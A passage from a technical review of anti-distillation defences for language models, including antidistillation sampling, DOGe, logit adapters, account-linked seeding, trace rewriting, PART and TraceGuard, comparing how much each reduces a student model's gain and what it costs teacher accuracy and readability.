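Reweighting did not improve students of the normal teacher, so its benefit came from undoing the defences. Measured against the untrained student's score of 0.8%, antidistillation sampling removed about 41% of the passive student's gain on GSM8K but only 9% of the adaptive student's. Product-of-Experts removed 32% and 13%, respectively. The student's real ability is probably higher than this baseline, and using a higher baseline would raise all four shares, but the gap between passive and adaptive students would remain.

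The adaptive student did more than skip obviously broken text. Allouah and colleagues trained passive students after discarding traces that contained an unexpected script or repeated a token more than eight times in a row. This filter raised the passive students' scores by 2.6 points for antidistillation sampling and 5.5 for Product-of-Experts. Adaptive students trained on the unfiltered traces scored 15.7 and 12.7 points higher than the passive students trained on filtered traces.

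These results bear on the argument from shared usefulness because they show which traces were more valuable for training the student. In an example from Allouah and colleagues, a clear step-by-step solution has a high value and a trace that decays into one repeated word has a low one. A reader would also choose the step-by-step solution, but a few examples cannot show how closely usefulness to readers and usefulness for training go together across thousands of traces.

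A language model graded how easily a reader could check each trace, and it gave more high scores to traces from Product-of-Experts than to those from antidistillation sampling. Its grades agreed fairly well with a human's on a sample of 30.

The adaptive student kept its advantage when Allouah and colleagues changed the proxy. With a proxy half the size, antidistillation sampling at its original strength cut the teacher's accuracy to 21%. After they lowered the strength, the teacher's accuracy recovered to 82%, and the adaptive student beat the passive one by 12 points.

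The experiments cover only small models and mathematics, and the MATH results vary considerably between runs. But Allouah and colleagues describe the leakage they measured as a lower bound because the developer used a weak attack, sending no new queries and rewriting nothing.

### A student that can use any training method

Hartman and Choraria define a game with a much freer developer. The provider chooses a dataset D from an allowed set, and the developer then chooses the best training procedure A from a set F:

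max over D, min over A in F, of the expected loss of the student A(D)

F can include filtering, rewriting and further training, so this is closer to what real developers do. Hartman and Choraria do not solve the game, and they leave open how much a defence can achieve.

By this definition, the defence fails if F includes a procedure that rebuilds good traces from D, even if a simpler student does badly on the same text. A claim that text is unteachable therefore means little without a specified F. Libon and colleagues suggest stating how many queries the developer can send, how much other data it has, and how it can interact with the provider's service.

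Hartman and Choraria also restrict the provider to changes that are hard to detect. For defences that delete sentences, they prove that detectability grows at most in proportion to the number of sentences deleted, assuming each token depends on only a limited stretch of earlier text. Subtle changes make filtering harder, but a developer who rewrites every trace does not need to find the changes.

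### Making answers repeat across accounts

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the argument by leaving each answer as useful as it was. Its defence targets developers who spread queries over many accounts to escape notice and then pool the answers. These developers need the answers to differ, but an ordinary reader has one account and does not care what other customers receive.

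A computer's random choices come from a number called a seed, and the same seed produces the same choices. The provider sorts queries into buckets by meaning and counts how many queries each account has sent to each bucket. The bucket and the count determine the seed. If two accounts each send their third question about compound interest, they get the same seed and probably similar answers. No account gets the same seed twice, so its answers are as varied as usual and follow the teacher's usual distribution.

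In the simplest case there are no prompts, and each of K accounts receives the same T answers. The developer pays for KT answers but gets only T different ones. A standard result in learning theory bounds the gap between a student's average loss on its training data and on new data. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT) if all the answers are independent, but only in proportion to 1/√T if the accounts receive the same ones. With 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times as large as it would be with independent answers.

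When prompts fall into N buckets, the rate becomes 1/√(NT), plus an error that depends on how much the queries within each bucket differ. The defence should therefore hurt most when a developer uses many accounts to copy one narrow skill.

A larger upper bound does not prove that a student will do worse, although Diao and colleagues cite results showing that bounds of this type are tight up to a constant. The version with prompts also assumes that, for a fixed seed, a small change in the prompt changes the answer only slightly. This assumption is doubtful for text, because one different token near the start can change everything after it.

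The teacher, a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, answered ten versions of each question. Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.6% on GSM8K before training, 73.4% after training on independent answers and 62.7% after training on the linked ones. Across five combinations of student and benchmark, the defence removed between 19% and 44% of the gain from training on independent answers, leaving more than half of it in every case.

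The defence cannot reduce what a developer learns through a single account, because the answers each account receives are normal. A developer can therefore get around it by sending all similar questions from the same account. Diao and colleagues acknowledge this but expect it to be difficult, since the provider keeps the buckets secret. Sorting questions by topic might approximate the buckets well enough, although an account that asks thousands of questions about one topic would be easier to spot.

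## Experiments that change the teacher's choice of words

In the simplest test of altered text, a developer trains a student to copy the teacher's responses word for word, without filtering or rewriting them first. A defence that does little harm to the student in this test is unlikely to stop a more careful developer.

### Antidistillation sampling

Savani and colleagues first tested antidistillation sampling with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy model and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. The teacher is one of the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The benchmarks were GSM8K and MATH.

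Savani and colleagues raised λ in steps, recording at each step the accuracy of the teacher and of a student trained on its text. They did the same with ordinary sampling at increasing temperatures, so that they could compare students whose teachers were equally accurate. On GSM8K, as noted earlier, the student fell below its undistilled baseline when the teacher's accuracy was about 70%. With temperature alone, this happened when the teacher's accuracy was about 20%.

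A drop to 70% is still a heavy loss for users. In two later experiments, the same teacher scored 87% and 89% without a defence, so wrong answers would rise from about one in eight to almost one in three. Accuracy also falls quickly as λ rises. Savani and colleagues' teacher scored 82% at a λ of 0.0025, 71% at 0.0036 and 28% at 0.0065. They suggest that the most practical settings may be those that lower the teacher's accuracy by no more than five points.

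Allouah and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment with the same three models, as did Quoc Phong Dao and colleagues, who used antidistillation sampling as a point of comparison in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*. Students of the normal teacher scored about 57% in both experiments, but the scores of students trained on altered text differed widely. Allouah and colleagues' student scored 34% when the altered teacher scored 82%. Dao and colleagues' student scored 56% when the teacher scored 84.5%, and 51% when the teacher scored 79%. The two groups used different values of λ and slightly different training settings, and it is unclear what caused the gap. A provider therefore cannot tell from these results how much protection it would get by giving up five points of teacher accuracy.

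Dao and colleagues' results do agree with the original experiment on how accurate the teacher is when distillation stops helping the student. Their student scored 43.5% before distillation. After training on altered text, it scored 50.8% when the teacher was at 79% and 40.4% when the teacher was at 66%. A straight line between those results crosses the student's 43.5% baseline at a teacher accuracy of about 70%, as in the original experiment. Raising the temperature again hurt the student much less. At a temperature of 1.5, the teacher fell to 60%, but the student still scored 56%.

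On MATH, Dao and colleagues found almost no effect at any of the four values of λ they also used on GSM8K. The student scored between 13% and 14%, compared with 14.1% after normal training. Allouah and colleagues chose a higher value for MATH and saw the student's score fall from 15% to 9%, so Dao and colleagues' values may have been too low for this benchmark.

### DOGe: retraining the teacher's last layer

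Antidistillation sampling needs a proxy model running beside the teacher for every token. *DOGe* (Defensive Output Generation; Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by building the defence into the teacher.

The last layer of a language model turns the model's internal state into a score for every token. Li and colleagues freeze the rest of the teacher and retrain only this layer. In a slightly simplified form, the training minimises

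loss = L_normal − λ × KL(teacher ‖ proxy)

L_normal is the usual fine-tuning loss on the original teacher's responses, and it keeps the answers accurate. The second term lowers the loss when the teacher's probabilities differ from those of a small proxy model. It applies only to the reasoning, because a mask removes it for final-answer tokens.

Li and colleagues based DOGe on the assumption that small models learn well from text like that of other small models, so moving the teacher away from the proxy should make its text harder to learn from. Allouah and colleagues tested a blend of teacher and proxy, which moves the teacher towards the proxy but also harms students. Both methods can work because the blend removes some of the teacher's knowledge that the proxy lacks, while DOGe adds differences that don't help students learn anything useful.

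KL divergence does not distinguish useless differences from useful ones. It is also largest when the teacher generates tokens to which the proxy assigns almost no probability, and many of those are nonsense. Only the first term of the loss discourages the teacher from generating nonsense.

The main experiment trained the teacher's last layer for 100 steps on GSM8K questions. When the teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, its accuracy rose by 1.5 points on GSM8K and 0.8 on MATH, but fell by 2.4 on ARC, a set of school science questions, and by 0.1 on CommonsenseQA. Among the students, Llama-3.2-1B scored 12.9 points lower on GSM8K and 20.8 lower on MATH, and Gemma-3-1B scored 22.7 and 20.4 lower. Gemma also lost 39 points on CommonsenseQA, even though the defensive training had used only mathematics.

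It is unclear what these students scored lower than, because Li and colleagues define the reference student in one passage as a student distilled from the normal teacher and in another as the student before any distillation. Under the first definition, the students may still have gained something from the altered text, while under the second, they all ended up worse than before distillation. The share of the gain removed cannot be calculated under either definition.

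The strength setting, λ, has a narrow useful range. At a third of the default value, the defence gave only modest protection, and at about three times the default, the performance of both the teacher and the student fell to nearly zero. Li and colleagues acknowledge that finding a good value takes an extensive search. Each value tried requires another training run, although the finished teacher generates text at its normal speed.

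Dao and colleagues reran DOGe with its official code and tuned its main settings. In some runs, the teacher scored about 31% on GSM8K. In the usable runs, teachers scored 83–87% and students 55–57%, so the students lost very little accuracy. Ma and colleagues also report that earlier defences substantially reduced the teacher's accuracy in their tests.

### Conflict-aware logit adapters

Dao and colleagues also move the work from generation to training, but they leave the original teacher unchanged. They attach a small trainable module, called an adapter, which reads the teacher's internal state h and produces a correction A(h) to the token scores (logits):

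altered scores = normal scores + δ A(h)

When δ is 0 the teacher writes normally, and when δ is 1 the correction applies in full. A provider can change δ at any time, but changing the strength of DOGe requires retraining.

The adapter has to learn two things that often conflict, one of which is to harm students. For each batch of the teacher's reasoning traces, Dao and colleagues shift a proxy model's parameters slightly in the direction that makes it worse at predicting those traces. They then train the adapter to move the teacher's probabilities towards those of the worsened proxy, with more weight on positions where its predictions are less certain. Antidistillation sampling similarly favours tokens to which a slightly worse proxy gives more probability.

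The adapter must also keep the text accurate and readable. One penalty keeps the altered probabilities close to the teacher's normal ones. Another keeps them compatible with a prediction from one of the teacher's middle layers, which Dao and colleagues expect to favour fluent continuations. These two comparisons, and the one with the worsened proxy, each cover only the 50 tokens to which the relevant model assigns the highest probability, so that training doesn't promote very improbable tokens.

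With a fixed balance between the two aims, the readability penalties could undo the defence. Dao and colleagues therefore recalculate the balance at every step. If u is the gradient for readability and a is the gradient for harm to students, the combined gradient is

u + w a, where w = max(0, κ − ⟨u, a⟩ / ‖a‖²)

The fraction measures how much of the harm direction is already present in u, and κ is the minimum required, which was 0.5 in the experiments. If the fraction is 0.6, w is 0 and the adapter follows the readability gradient alone. If the fraction is −0.4, the two aims conflict and w rises to 0.9. Dao and colleagues prove that this choice of w makes the smallest change to u that meets the minimum.

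The adapter was trained on 6,800 mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-1.5B as the proxy. The provider doesn't need the proxy after training, so using the adapter takes little extra computation. Generating a batch of responses took 1.2 times as long as normal with the adapter and 3.5 times as long with antidistillation sampling. Antidistillation sampling also nearly doubled peak memory use, while the adapter barely changed it.

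### Comparing the methods

Dao and colleagues tested all of these methods on GSM8K with the same teacher and student. They did not train a student on text the teacher generated at its default settings, so the closest result to normal training comes from the student trained on text sampled at a temperature of 0.9. The shares below use that student's score of 57.5% as c and the undistilled student's score of 43.5% as b. GPT-4o mini graded fluency from 1 to 100 and was told to ignore whether the mathematics was right. The figures are averages of three runs, except for the DOGe row and the generation times.

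| Method and setting | Teacher's accuracy (%) | Student's accuracy (%) | Share of gain removed | Fluency | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.9 | 89.4 | 57.5 | 0% | 97 | 1 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 59.8 | 56.1 | 10% | 37 | 1 |
| Antidistillation sampling, medium | 84.5 | 56.3 | 9% | 88 | 3.5 |
| Antidistillation sampling, strong | 79.1 | 50.8 | 48% | 65 | 3.5 |
| Antidistillation sampling, strongest | 66.3 | 40.4 | 122% | 37 | 3.5 |
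| Adapter, medium | 83.0 | 52.2 | 38% | 94 | 1.2 |
| Adapter, strong | 79.9 | 47.7 | 70% | 88 | 1.2 |
| Adapter, strongest | 68.2 | 39.2 | 131% | 79 | 1.2 |
| DOGe, usable runs | 83–87 | 55–57 | 4–18% | not reported | not reported |

The adapter removed more of the student's gain than antidistillation sampling did at similar teacher accuracies, and it left the text more fluent. However, the estimates of the share of the gain removed are imprecise. Normal training raised the student's score by only 14 points, so a one-point error changes the share by about seven percentage points, and scores often varied by one or two points between runs.

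The adapter lowered the teacher's score by about as many points as the student's. At its strong setting, the teacher lost 9.4 points and the student lost 9.8. Antidistillation sampling at its strong setting lowered the teacher's score by 10.3 points and the student's by only 6.7. Both results are a much worse tradeoff than Allouah and colleagues found for antidistillation sampling, where the teacher lost 5 points and the student lost 23.

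The 41% calculated from Allouah and colleagues' scores is not comparable with the shares in the table, because they scored the same student at 0.8% before distillation rather than 43.5%. The gap probably comes from differences in how each group prompted the student and read its answers. If 43.5% is closer to the student's real ability, then Allouah and colleagues' version of antidistillation sampling removed about 167% of the gain from distillation, leaving the student worse than it was before.

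The adapter's lead may also come partly from its sampling settings. Dao and colleagues sampled the adapter's text at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.75 but used 0.9 to 1.0 for antidistillation sampling. They also describe limiting the adapter's choices to the 50 most likely tokens, and mention no such limit for antidistillation sampling. A lower temperature and a token limit would each make text cleaner with any method.

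It is also uncertain how much the more elaborate parts of the training contribute. The student scored 41.0% without the worsened proxy, at a teacher accuracy of 66%, and 42.0% without the changing balance, at a similar teacher accuracy. Dao and colleagues compare these scores with 34.2% for the full method, but that figure comes from a single run. Over three runs, the full method averaged 39.2% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so the differences could be noise.

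The results also depend on the student. When Dao and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on the same traces, it scored between 4 and 8 points lower with the adapter than with antidistillation sampling at every strength. When the student was Qwen2.5-3B, antidistillation sampling lowered its score more than the adapter did at the two strongest settings. At the strongest, the student scored 54.3% with antidistillation sampling and 67.7% with the adapter. Qwen2.5-3B was also the proxy for antidistillation sampling, so the proxy and the student were the same model. This fits the derivation, which uses the proxy's gradients in place of the student's.

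### Correct answers with useless reasoning

Dao and colleagues use the term "anti-distillation hacking" for outputs in which a correct answer follows degraded reasoning. The reasoning may contain nonsense words, fragments in other languages or endless repetition, which makes it useless to a reader. Accuracy scores do not fall, because the answer is still correct.

In one of Dao and colleagues' examples from antidistillation sampling, the teacher had to find the total thickness of four books. It correctly calculated 188 mm, then repeated the calculation with invented words such as "pistotika" attached to each line, and added about 23 lines of junk. In another, the teacher wrote "Piston" about 300 times before correctly answering that a farmer needs two more cows. In both cases the altered teacher scored between 79% and 84% overall, so the method had not plainly broken down at these settings.

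The original experiments produced similar text. In one of Savani and colleagues' examples, about a painter who sells twice as many pictures as the month before, the reasoning trace contained repetitions of the word "fiber" and then a refusal to help with painting charges. The stated reason was that the model's job was to provide XML-RPC requests, a type of message between computers. The solution after the trace was clear and correct. A customer who read only the solution would have lost nothing, but the trace contained no method to check.

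DOGe can fail in the same way. Li and colleagues show a trace that mixes languages and contains meaningless reasoning but still reaches the right answer, though they call such cases rare. In what they present as a typical success, the reasoning stays coherent but contains many more expressions of doubt and unnecessary checks. Hartman and Choraria are more critical and find that DOGe's traces change topic abruptly or repeat themselves in different words. They give the example "savings account vertical straight line" from a school arithmetic problem.

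Li and colleagues asked another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, whether the reasoning sounded natural. It judged 19% to 31% of traces unnatural, depending on the benchmark. These figures are approximate at best, because only 30 traces were tested per benchmark and none of the four reported percentages corresponds to a whole number of traces. They give no figure for the normal teacher, whose reasoning may sometimes sound unnatural too.

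Accuracy remains high partly because of how researchers measure it. Dao and colleagues add a "Final Answer" heading and the opening of an answer box, so the teacher only has to fill in the value. Without this prompt, a teacher stuck in a loop would run out of space before answering. Chat services do not normally add such a prompt, so their users might receive fewer correct answers than the reported accuracies suggest.

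The adapter reduces the problem but does not remove it. Some of its traces contain stray words such as "absurd", and in one example at the strongest setting the teacher produced about a thousand blank lines instead of reasoning. The adapter scores much better on fluency, but the grader had instructions to fail any text containing non-English characters, so a clear solution with one Chinese word could score as badly as 900 repetitions of the same character.

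A small check by hand found a narrower gap. For each of 50 GSM8K problems, Dao and colleagues examined one trace from each method without knowing which method had produced it, with teacher accuracy at about 79%. They accepted a trace only if its steps were correct and complete and led to the stated answer. They accepted 36 traces from the adapter and 31 from antidistillation sampling, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among traces with a correct final answer, 6 of 42 from the adapter and 9 of 40 from antidistillation sampling failed the check. The check did not include traces from the normal teacher, which also contain mistakes.

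Obvious nonsense does not explain most of the harm to students. When Allouah and colleagues filtered out such text, the student regained only 2.6 of the 23 points it had lost to antidistillation sampling. Dao and colleagues used a different filter, which removed the fifth of traces that the untrained student predicted least well. At a teacher accuracy of about 79%, this raised the score of the adapter's student from 47.3% to 51.8%, while the score of the student trained on antidistillation sampling's output stayed at about 50%. This simple filter therefore cancelled the adapter's lead at that setting, although the adapter's text looked cleaner.

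### What small models and school mathematics leave open

The teachers in these experiments had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the students had 3 billion at most. Commercial teachers are far larger, and it is hard to predict how the results would change with size. A larger teacher may put more probability on its top choice for each token, which would leave antidistillation sampling fewer likely alternatives to choose from. It may also recover better after an odd token and so lose less accuracy at a given strength.

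Stronger students are a more immediate concern. Qwen2.5-3B scored 67.7% after training on the adapter's most heavily altered text, while the teacher that wrote the text scored 65.1%. A student that can already do school arithmetic has little to learn from such a teacher and can be unaffected by much of what is wrong with the text. A company trying to catch up with a leading model would start from a strong student and use the teacher for skills that the student lacks. GSM8K cannot test this, because even the weaker Llama student solved more than 40% of the problems before training on any of the teacher's text.

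There is little evidence from other subjects. Dao and colleagues also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects. The strongest antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's score by 7.7 points and the student's by 7.6, which removed about 30% of the student's gain from distillation. The strongest adapter removed 16%. The undistilled student had scored 25.6%, about what guessing would give with four options. It probably knew more than that score suggests, in which case its real gain was smaller and these percentages are too low. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, students scored between 19% and 32% whatever the method, which is too close to guessing to compare the defences.

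These students trained on a few thousand traces from a single source. Dao and colleagues did not test larger training sets or students that also learn from other data, and either could dilute the effect of altered text.

Mathematics problems also suit these defences unusually well, because most of the value lies in a short final answer that a program can check. Code is harder to alter safely, since one wrong token can stop a program from running. An essay or a piece of legal advice has no separate final answer that could stay intact while the rest gets worse, so any wording a provider changes to harm a student model is part of what the customer paid for.

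## Experiments that rewrite finished reasoning traces

Trace rewriting does not affect the teacher's reasoning, because the provider changes the trace only after it is finished. It is hard to know which changes will harm a student model, but research on ordinary distillation gives some guidance.

### What a student learns from a trace

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged reasoning traces to see which kinds of damage made them less useful for training. They started with 4,618 correct solutions to mathematics problems, written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, and trained a student model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on versions damaged in different ways. The student averaged 56.7% on four mathematics benchmarks before training and 66.3% after training on the intact traces. The table gives its average after each kind of damage, and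 the share of the 9.6-point gain that the damage removed.

| Change to the traces | Student's average (%) | Share of gain removed |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all digits randomised | 64.2 | 22% |
| Only traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 | 33% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 | 34% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 | 45% |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 | 663% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 | 95% |
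| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 | 133% |
| Irrelevant steps inserted, at the 67% level | 52.0 | 149% |

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters much more than the content of its steps. The ranking supports this, except when every digit is random. They call the 3.2 points lost to wrong answers a small effect, but that is a third of what the student gained. The smaller losses are also hard to measure. Removing 20% of the reasoning keywords hurt the student more than removing 50%, which is hard to explain unless differences of about three points are mostly noise.

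A likely explanation is that the student has to write its own trace for each new problem. A trace with wrong digits still shows where a calculation or check belongs, and a student that can already do arithmetic will fill in better numbers. Shuffled or missing steps train it to write conclusions before deriving them.

If this is right, swapping words or planting errors should give a provider little protection, and removing or reordering steps should give much more. Planting errors would be an especially bad choice because it would mislead customers who check the reasoning and barely slow down anyone training a model on it.

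The student in this experiment already scored 84.8% on one of the benchmarks, so it mostly needed to learn how to reason at length. False content would probably do more harm to a student that relied on the teacher for unfamiliar facts.

### Rewriting by instruction

The simplest way to rewrite a trace is to ask another language model to do it. Ma and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher and gpt-oss-120b as the rewriter. They first instructed the rewriter to make the trace unhelpful for distillation while keeping the correct answer.

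Ma and colleagues then searched automatically for a better instruction. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, proposed new wordings over five rounds. They scored each wording by rewriting traces for 100 GSM8K problems, training three small proxy models on them, and measuring how far the proxies' accuracy fell on 100 other problems. The highest-scoring instruction specifies an "esoteric, formal, and densely technical" vocabulary that a non-specialist would struggle to follow, and does not mention distillation.

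The table shows accuracy in per cent with normal traces and then with traces rewritten under this instruction.

| Benchmark | Teacher | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.8 → 91.6 | 30.1 → 5.9 | 57.7 → 8.6 | 74.9 → 13.6 |
| MATH | 64.8 → 87.1 | 8.2 → 5.3 | 15.4 → 8.2 | 44.2 → 13.7 |
| MMLU | 62.7 → 75.4 | 39.4 → 30.7 | 52.4 → 39.4 | 53.8 → 43.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 29.7 → 64.4 | 15.1 → 11.0 | 30.1 → 17.3 | 31.3 → 18.3 |

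MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Rewriting reduced only the smallest student to about 10% on it, close to guessing, although Ma and colleagues write this of students in general. The other two scored 17% and 18%. Rewriting's advantage over other defences also shrinks outside mathematics. On MMLU, antidistillation sampling lowered the three students' scores by about as much as rewriting did, and lowered the teacher's by only 1.8 points.

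The teacher scores higher because the rewriter, a far larger model, corrects the teacher's mistakes. When the 7-billion-parameter teacher rewrote its own traces, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 88.8% to 88.1%, and Llama-3.2-3B lost 27.5 points instead of the 49.1 it lost with the larger rewriter. When gpt-oss-120b was both teacher and rewriter, its accuracy fell from 93.5% to 93.3% and the student lost 34.6 points. A company protecting its best model has no better model to do the rewriting, so these smaller but still large effects are more realistic.

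The rewriting has to be a separate step. Ma and colleagues also told the teacher to reason in dense technical language from the start, and students trained on the resulting traces scored within about three points of normal. The teacher may have ignored the instruction while reasoning.

### Why the students fell so far

On GSM8K, students trained on rewritten traces did only slightly better than students trained on final answers alone, which scored between 4% and 6%. Ma and colleagues do not report these students' scores before distillation, but in Dao and colleagues' experiments, an undistilled Llama-3.2-3B scored 43.5% on GSM8K. Training on rewritten traces therefore seems to have made that model much worse.

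The student probably learned to skip the working by imitating text that does, and got its answers wrong as a result. It is unlikely to have forgotten arithmetic, so its accuracy may be easier to restore than if it had lost that knowledge.

*Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) breaks the rewriting into stages, which helps to show what makes the rewritten traces poor training data. A small model first reduces the trace to a list of brief claims and records which claims depend on which. A program then merges neighbouring claims into blocks of up to four. Finally, the teacher turns the blocks back into prose, under an instruction that bans step-by-step derivations and connecting words such as "therefore" and requires the same "esoteric, formal, and densely technical" style. The original final answer is attached at the end, so the teacher's measured accuracy stays the same.

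On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B scored 66.3% after training on normal traces. Training on the bare list of claims lowered this to 44.3%. Turning the claims into dense prose lowered it to 24.5%, and merging the claims before writing the prose lowered it to 19.0%. Compression therefore accounted for almost half of the total drop, which is consistent with the earlier experiment with deleted steps. The wording accounted for nearly as much, which is more surprising if structure is what matters. But the instruction for the prose also required hiding intermediate results, so the experiment does not separate the effect of style from that of missing steps.

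The four students' scores on MMLU-Pro in this experiment fell to between 4.5% and 12%. Scores below the 10% expected from guessing suggest that some students often failed to give a usable answer.

One published example is hard to reconcile with these results. The question is how many paws are on the ground when six dogs stand on their back legs and six stand on all fours. The rewritten trace still contains both multiplications and the final sum in plain conversational English, so a student model could easily learn the method from it. The teacher model evidently did not always follow its instructions, and it is unclear which features of the other traces caused such large losses.

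### The cost to readers

Both groups measured readability by having a language model grade the traces. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave Ma and colleagues' rewritten traces an average of 3.83 out of 5, compared with 4.01 for the originals. Li, Pan and colleagues report that naturalness scores from ChatGPT-5.5-Instant fell by no more than 6.2%.

These grades probably understate the harm to users. The instructions were designed to confuse non-specialists, but technical vocabulary does not easily confuse a large language model. A trace can also read smoothly while leaving out the step a user wanted to check.

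Rewriting also makes users wait longer, because the rewriter cannot start until the teacher has finished reasoning. In Li, Pan and colleagues' tests, editing took between 49% and 57% of the total running time, so it roughly doubled the time needed to produce a response.

### Do stronger students suffer more?

Ma and colleagues report that more capable students lose more. In the main GSM8K experiment, the students lost 24, 49 and 61 points, from weakest to strongest. Each lost between 80% and 85% of its normal score, so the stronger students lost more points mainly because their normal scores were higher. On MATH, however, the proportion lost rose from 35% for the weakest student to 69% for the strongest.

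Training on rewritten traces also left two models that were already good at mathematics far worse than they were before any distillation. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B fell from its undistilled score of 95.3% to 43.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 86.5% to 30.4%.

Before training, however, Qwen3-4B already scored higher than the teacher on both GSM8K and MATH, so there was no reason to train it on this teacher's traces. The experiment shows that rewritten traces can damage a capable model, but not whether they would stop such a model from learning a skill it lacks.

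A developer might try to repair the traces before training. Ma and colleagues simulated this with a small paraphrasing program called Parrot, and the students' GSM8K scores fell by another 2 to 7 points. This is expected if the problem is missing steps, since rewording a trace does not restore them. Using a large language model to work out the missing steps would be a much harder test.

### Rewriting by gradient

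Ma and colleagues also tried a more mathematical approach. A language model represents each token internally as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and small changes to those numbers can be calculated rather than guessed. The method works as follows:

1. Take the embeddings of a finished trace, leaving out the final answer.
2. Imagine training a proxy model on the trace for one step, and calculate how changing each embedding would raise the proxy's error on held-out problems.
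3. Move the embeddings slightly in that direction, keeping them within a fixed distance of the originals, and repeat ten times.
4. Replace each altered embedding with the real token closest to it.

The second step takes a lot of computation, so they also tested a shortcut that makes the trace itself harder for the proxy to predict. It was the most effective gradient method for two of the three students on GSM8K, lowering their scores by 17.7 and 36.5 points. The written instruction still lowered scores far more.

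A related method replaces whole tokens directly. It estimates which single replacement would hurt the proxy most, makes it, and repeats until it has changed 30 tokens. This lowered students' scores by only 3 to 10 points on GSM8K and 1 to 4 on MATH. Ma and colleagues think the effect was small because the method changed so few tokens, whereas the embedding method altered more than 100 per trace. The weak result also fits the experiments with random digits, since 30 out-of-place tokens in a long trace leave the order of the reasoning intact.

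### Rewriting that keeps the information

Compressing a reasoning trace removes some of what a reader wants. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents PART, a method meant to change traces in ways that matter to a student model but not to a human reader. PART removes the teacher model's self-talk, such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and puts each intermediate conclusion before the reasoning that supports it.

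The case for removing self-talk starts from how fine-tuning works. If a student gives probability p to the token that the teacher wrote, the size of the resulting correction to the student's token scores is

squared size = 1 − 2p + (sum of the squares of all the probabilities)

With only two possible tokens, the squared norm of the loss gradient with respect to the logits is 0.02 for a well-predicted token (p = 0.9) and 1.62 for a badly predicted one (p = 0.1). Words with low predicted probability therefore drive much of the training. Ding and colleagues found that students assign low probabilities to self-talk even as training proceeds, although these words contain little information about the problem.

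The reason for reordering is that people are used to reading a result before its proof, but a language model often cannot state a correct conclusion until it has written out the steps. This is because the model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token.

One of their examples concerns three restaurant workers with radios. Paraphrased and shortened, the change looks like this:

| Original trace | Rewritten trace |
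|---|---|
| Okay, let's see. Three people have radios that reach R metres, and one person can pass on a message between the other two. So the goal is to check whether all three can communicate. Hmm, but how exactly? | The goal is to check whether all three can communicate, possibly by passing on a message. Three people have radios that reach R metres. |

GPT-4o wrote the first set of altered traces, and Ding and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do the same. With a teacher as large as DeepSeek-R1, this smaller model adds about 4% to the computation.

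PART lowered students' scores less than dense rewriting did, but it was evaluated with larger students and harder tests. Across five students trained on about 17,000 traces, average scores in mathematics, programming and science fell by 6 to 11 points. The largest student, Qwen2.5-32B, fell from 69.8% to 63.7% on average and from 54.2% to 46.9% on the 2024 AIME.

Ding and colleagues don't report how their student models scored before distillation. Li, Cao and colleagues provide a rough baseline, since their instruction-tuned version of the 32B model scored 16.7% on the AIME before distillation. From that starting point, PART would have removed about a fifth of the student's gain.

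Ding and colleagues report only the combined effect of the changes, so it is also unclear how much each one contributes. Removing keywords did little in Li, Cao and colleagues' experiment, so reordering may account for most of the harm. Their result also suggests that large corrections during training are not always useful.

There is better evidence on how readers judge PART's traces than there is for the dense rewriting. Thirty-one people compared pairs of traces, mostly judging PART's versions to be about as informative as the originals and clearly preferring them to summaries. An automatic comparison of wording, at a fairly strict setting, found 91% of the original text in PART's versions and 18% in the summaries. But the participants only gave their impressions, and nobody tested whether they could find a mistake as easily in the reordered text.

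PART is easy to recognise. Self-talk words made up 2.9% of the original traces and 0.4% of the altered ones. A simple classifier that counts these words caught 88.3% of cases with a false alarm rate of 1%. Ding and colleagues present this as an advantage because a provider could use it to identify copied models. A developer could use the same count to detect that the defence is on.

### Deleting the sentences that steer the reasoning

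In *Protecting the Trace*, Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026) treat visibility as a weakness because a defence that is noticed is more likely to be filtered out. They therefore looked for the smallest change that would still do harm.

They began with a simple mathematical case. A provider picks k tokens in a trace, adds random noise to the scores from which each was drawn, and draws those tokens again. If the noise has total variance σ² at each token, and the tokens are treated as independent, then

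KL(altered text ‖ normal text) ≤ k σ² / 2

The KL divergence limits how well any test can tell the two kinds of text apart, so changing fewer tokens makes the defence harder to detect. Random noise worked badly because strong noise produced nonsense words mid-sentence and weak noise often left the original token in place.

Deleting whole sentences avoids broken grammar. Bogdan and colleagues found in 2025 that a few sentences in a reasoning trace, which they called thought anchors, have an unusually large effect on the model's final answer. In many of these sentences, the model makes a plan or doubts an earlier step. TraceGuard, the method in *Protecting the Trace*, finds likely anchors by their opening words. It deletes up to k sentences in the finished trace that begin with a phrase such as "Wait", "Hold on" or "Alternatively".

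In the abstract published by the machine-learning conference ICML, *Protecting the Trace* describes TraceGuard as a black-box method. It needs only the text, not a proxy model or access to the teacher's internal calculations. It cannot change the final answer, and running it takes almost no compute.

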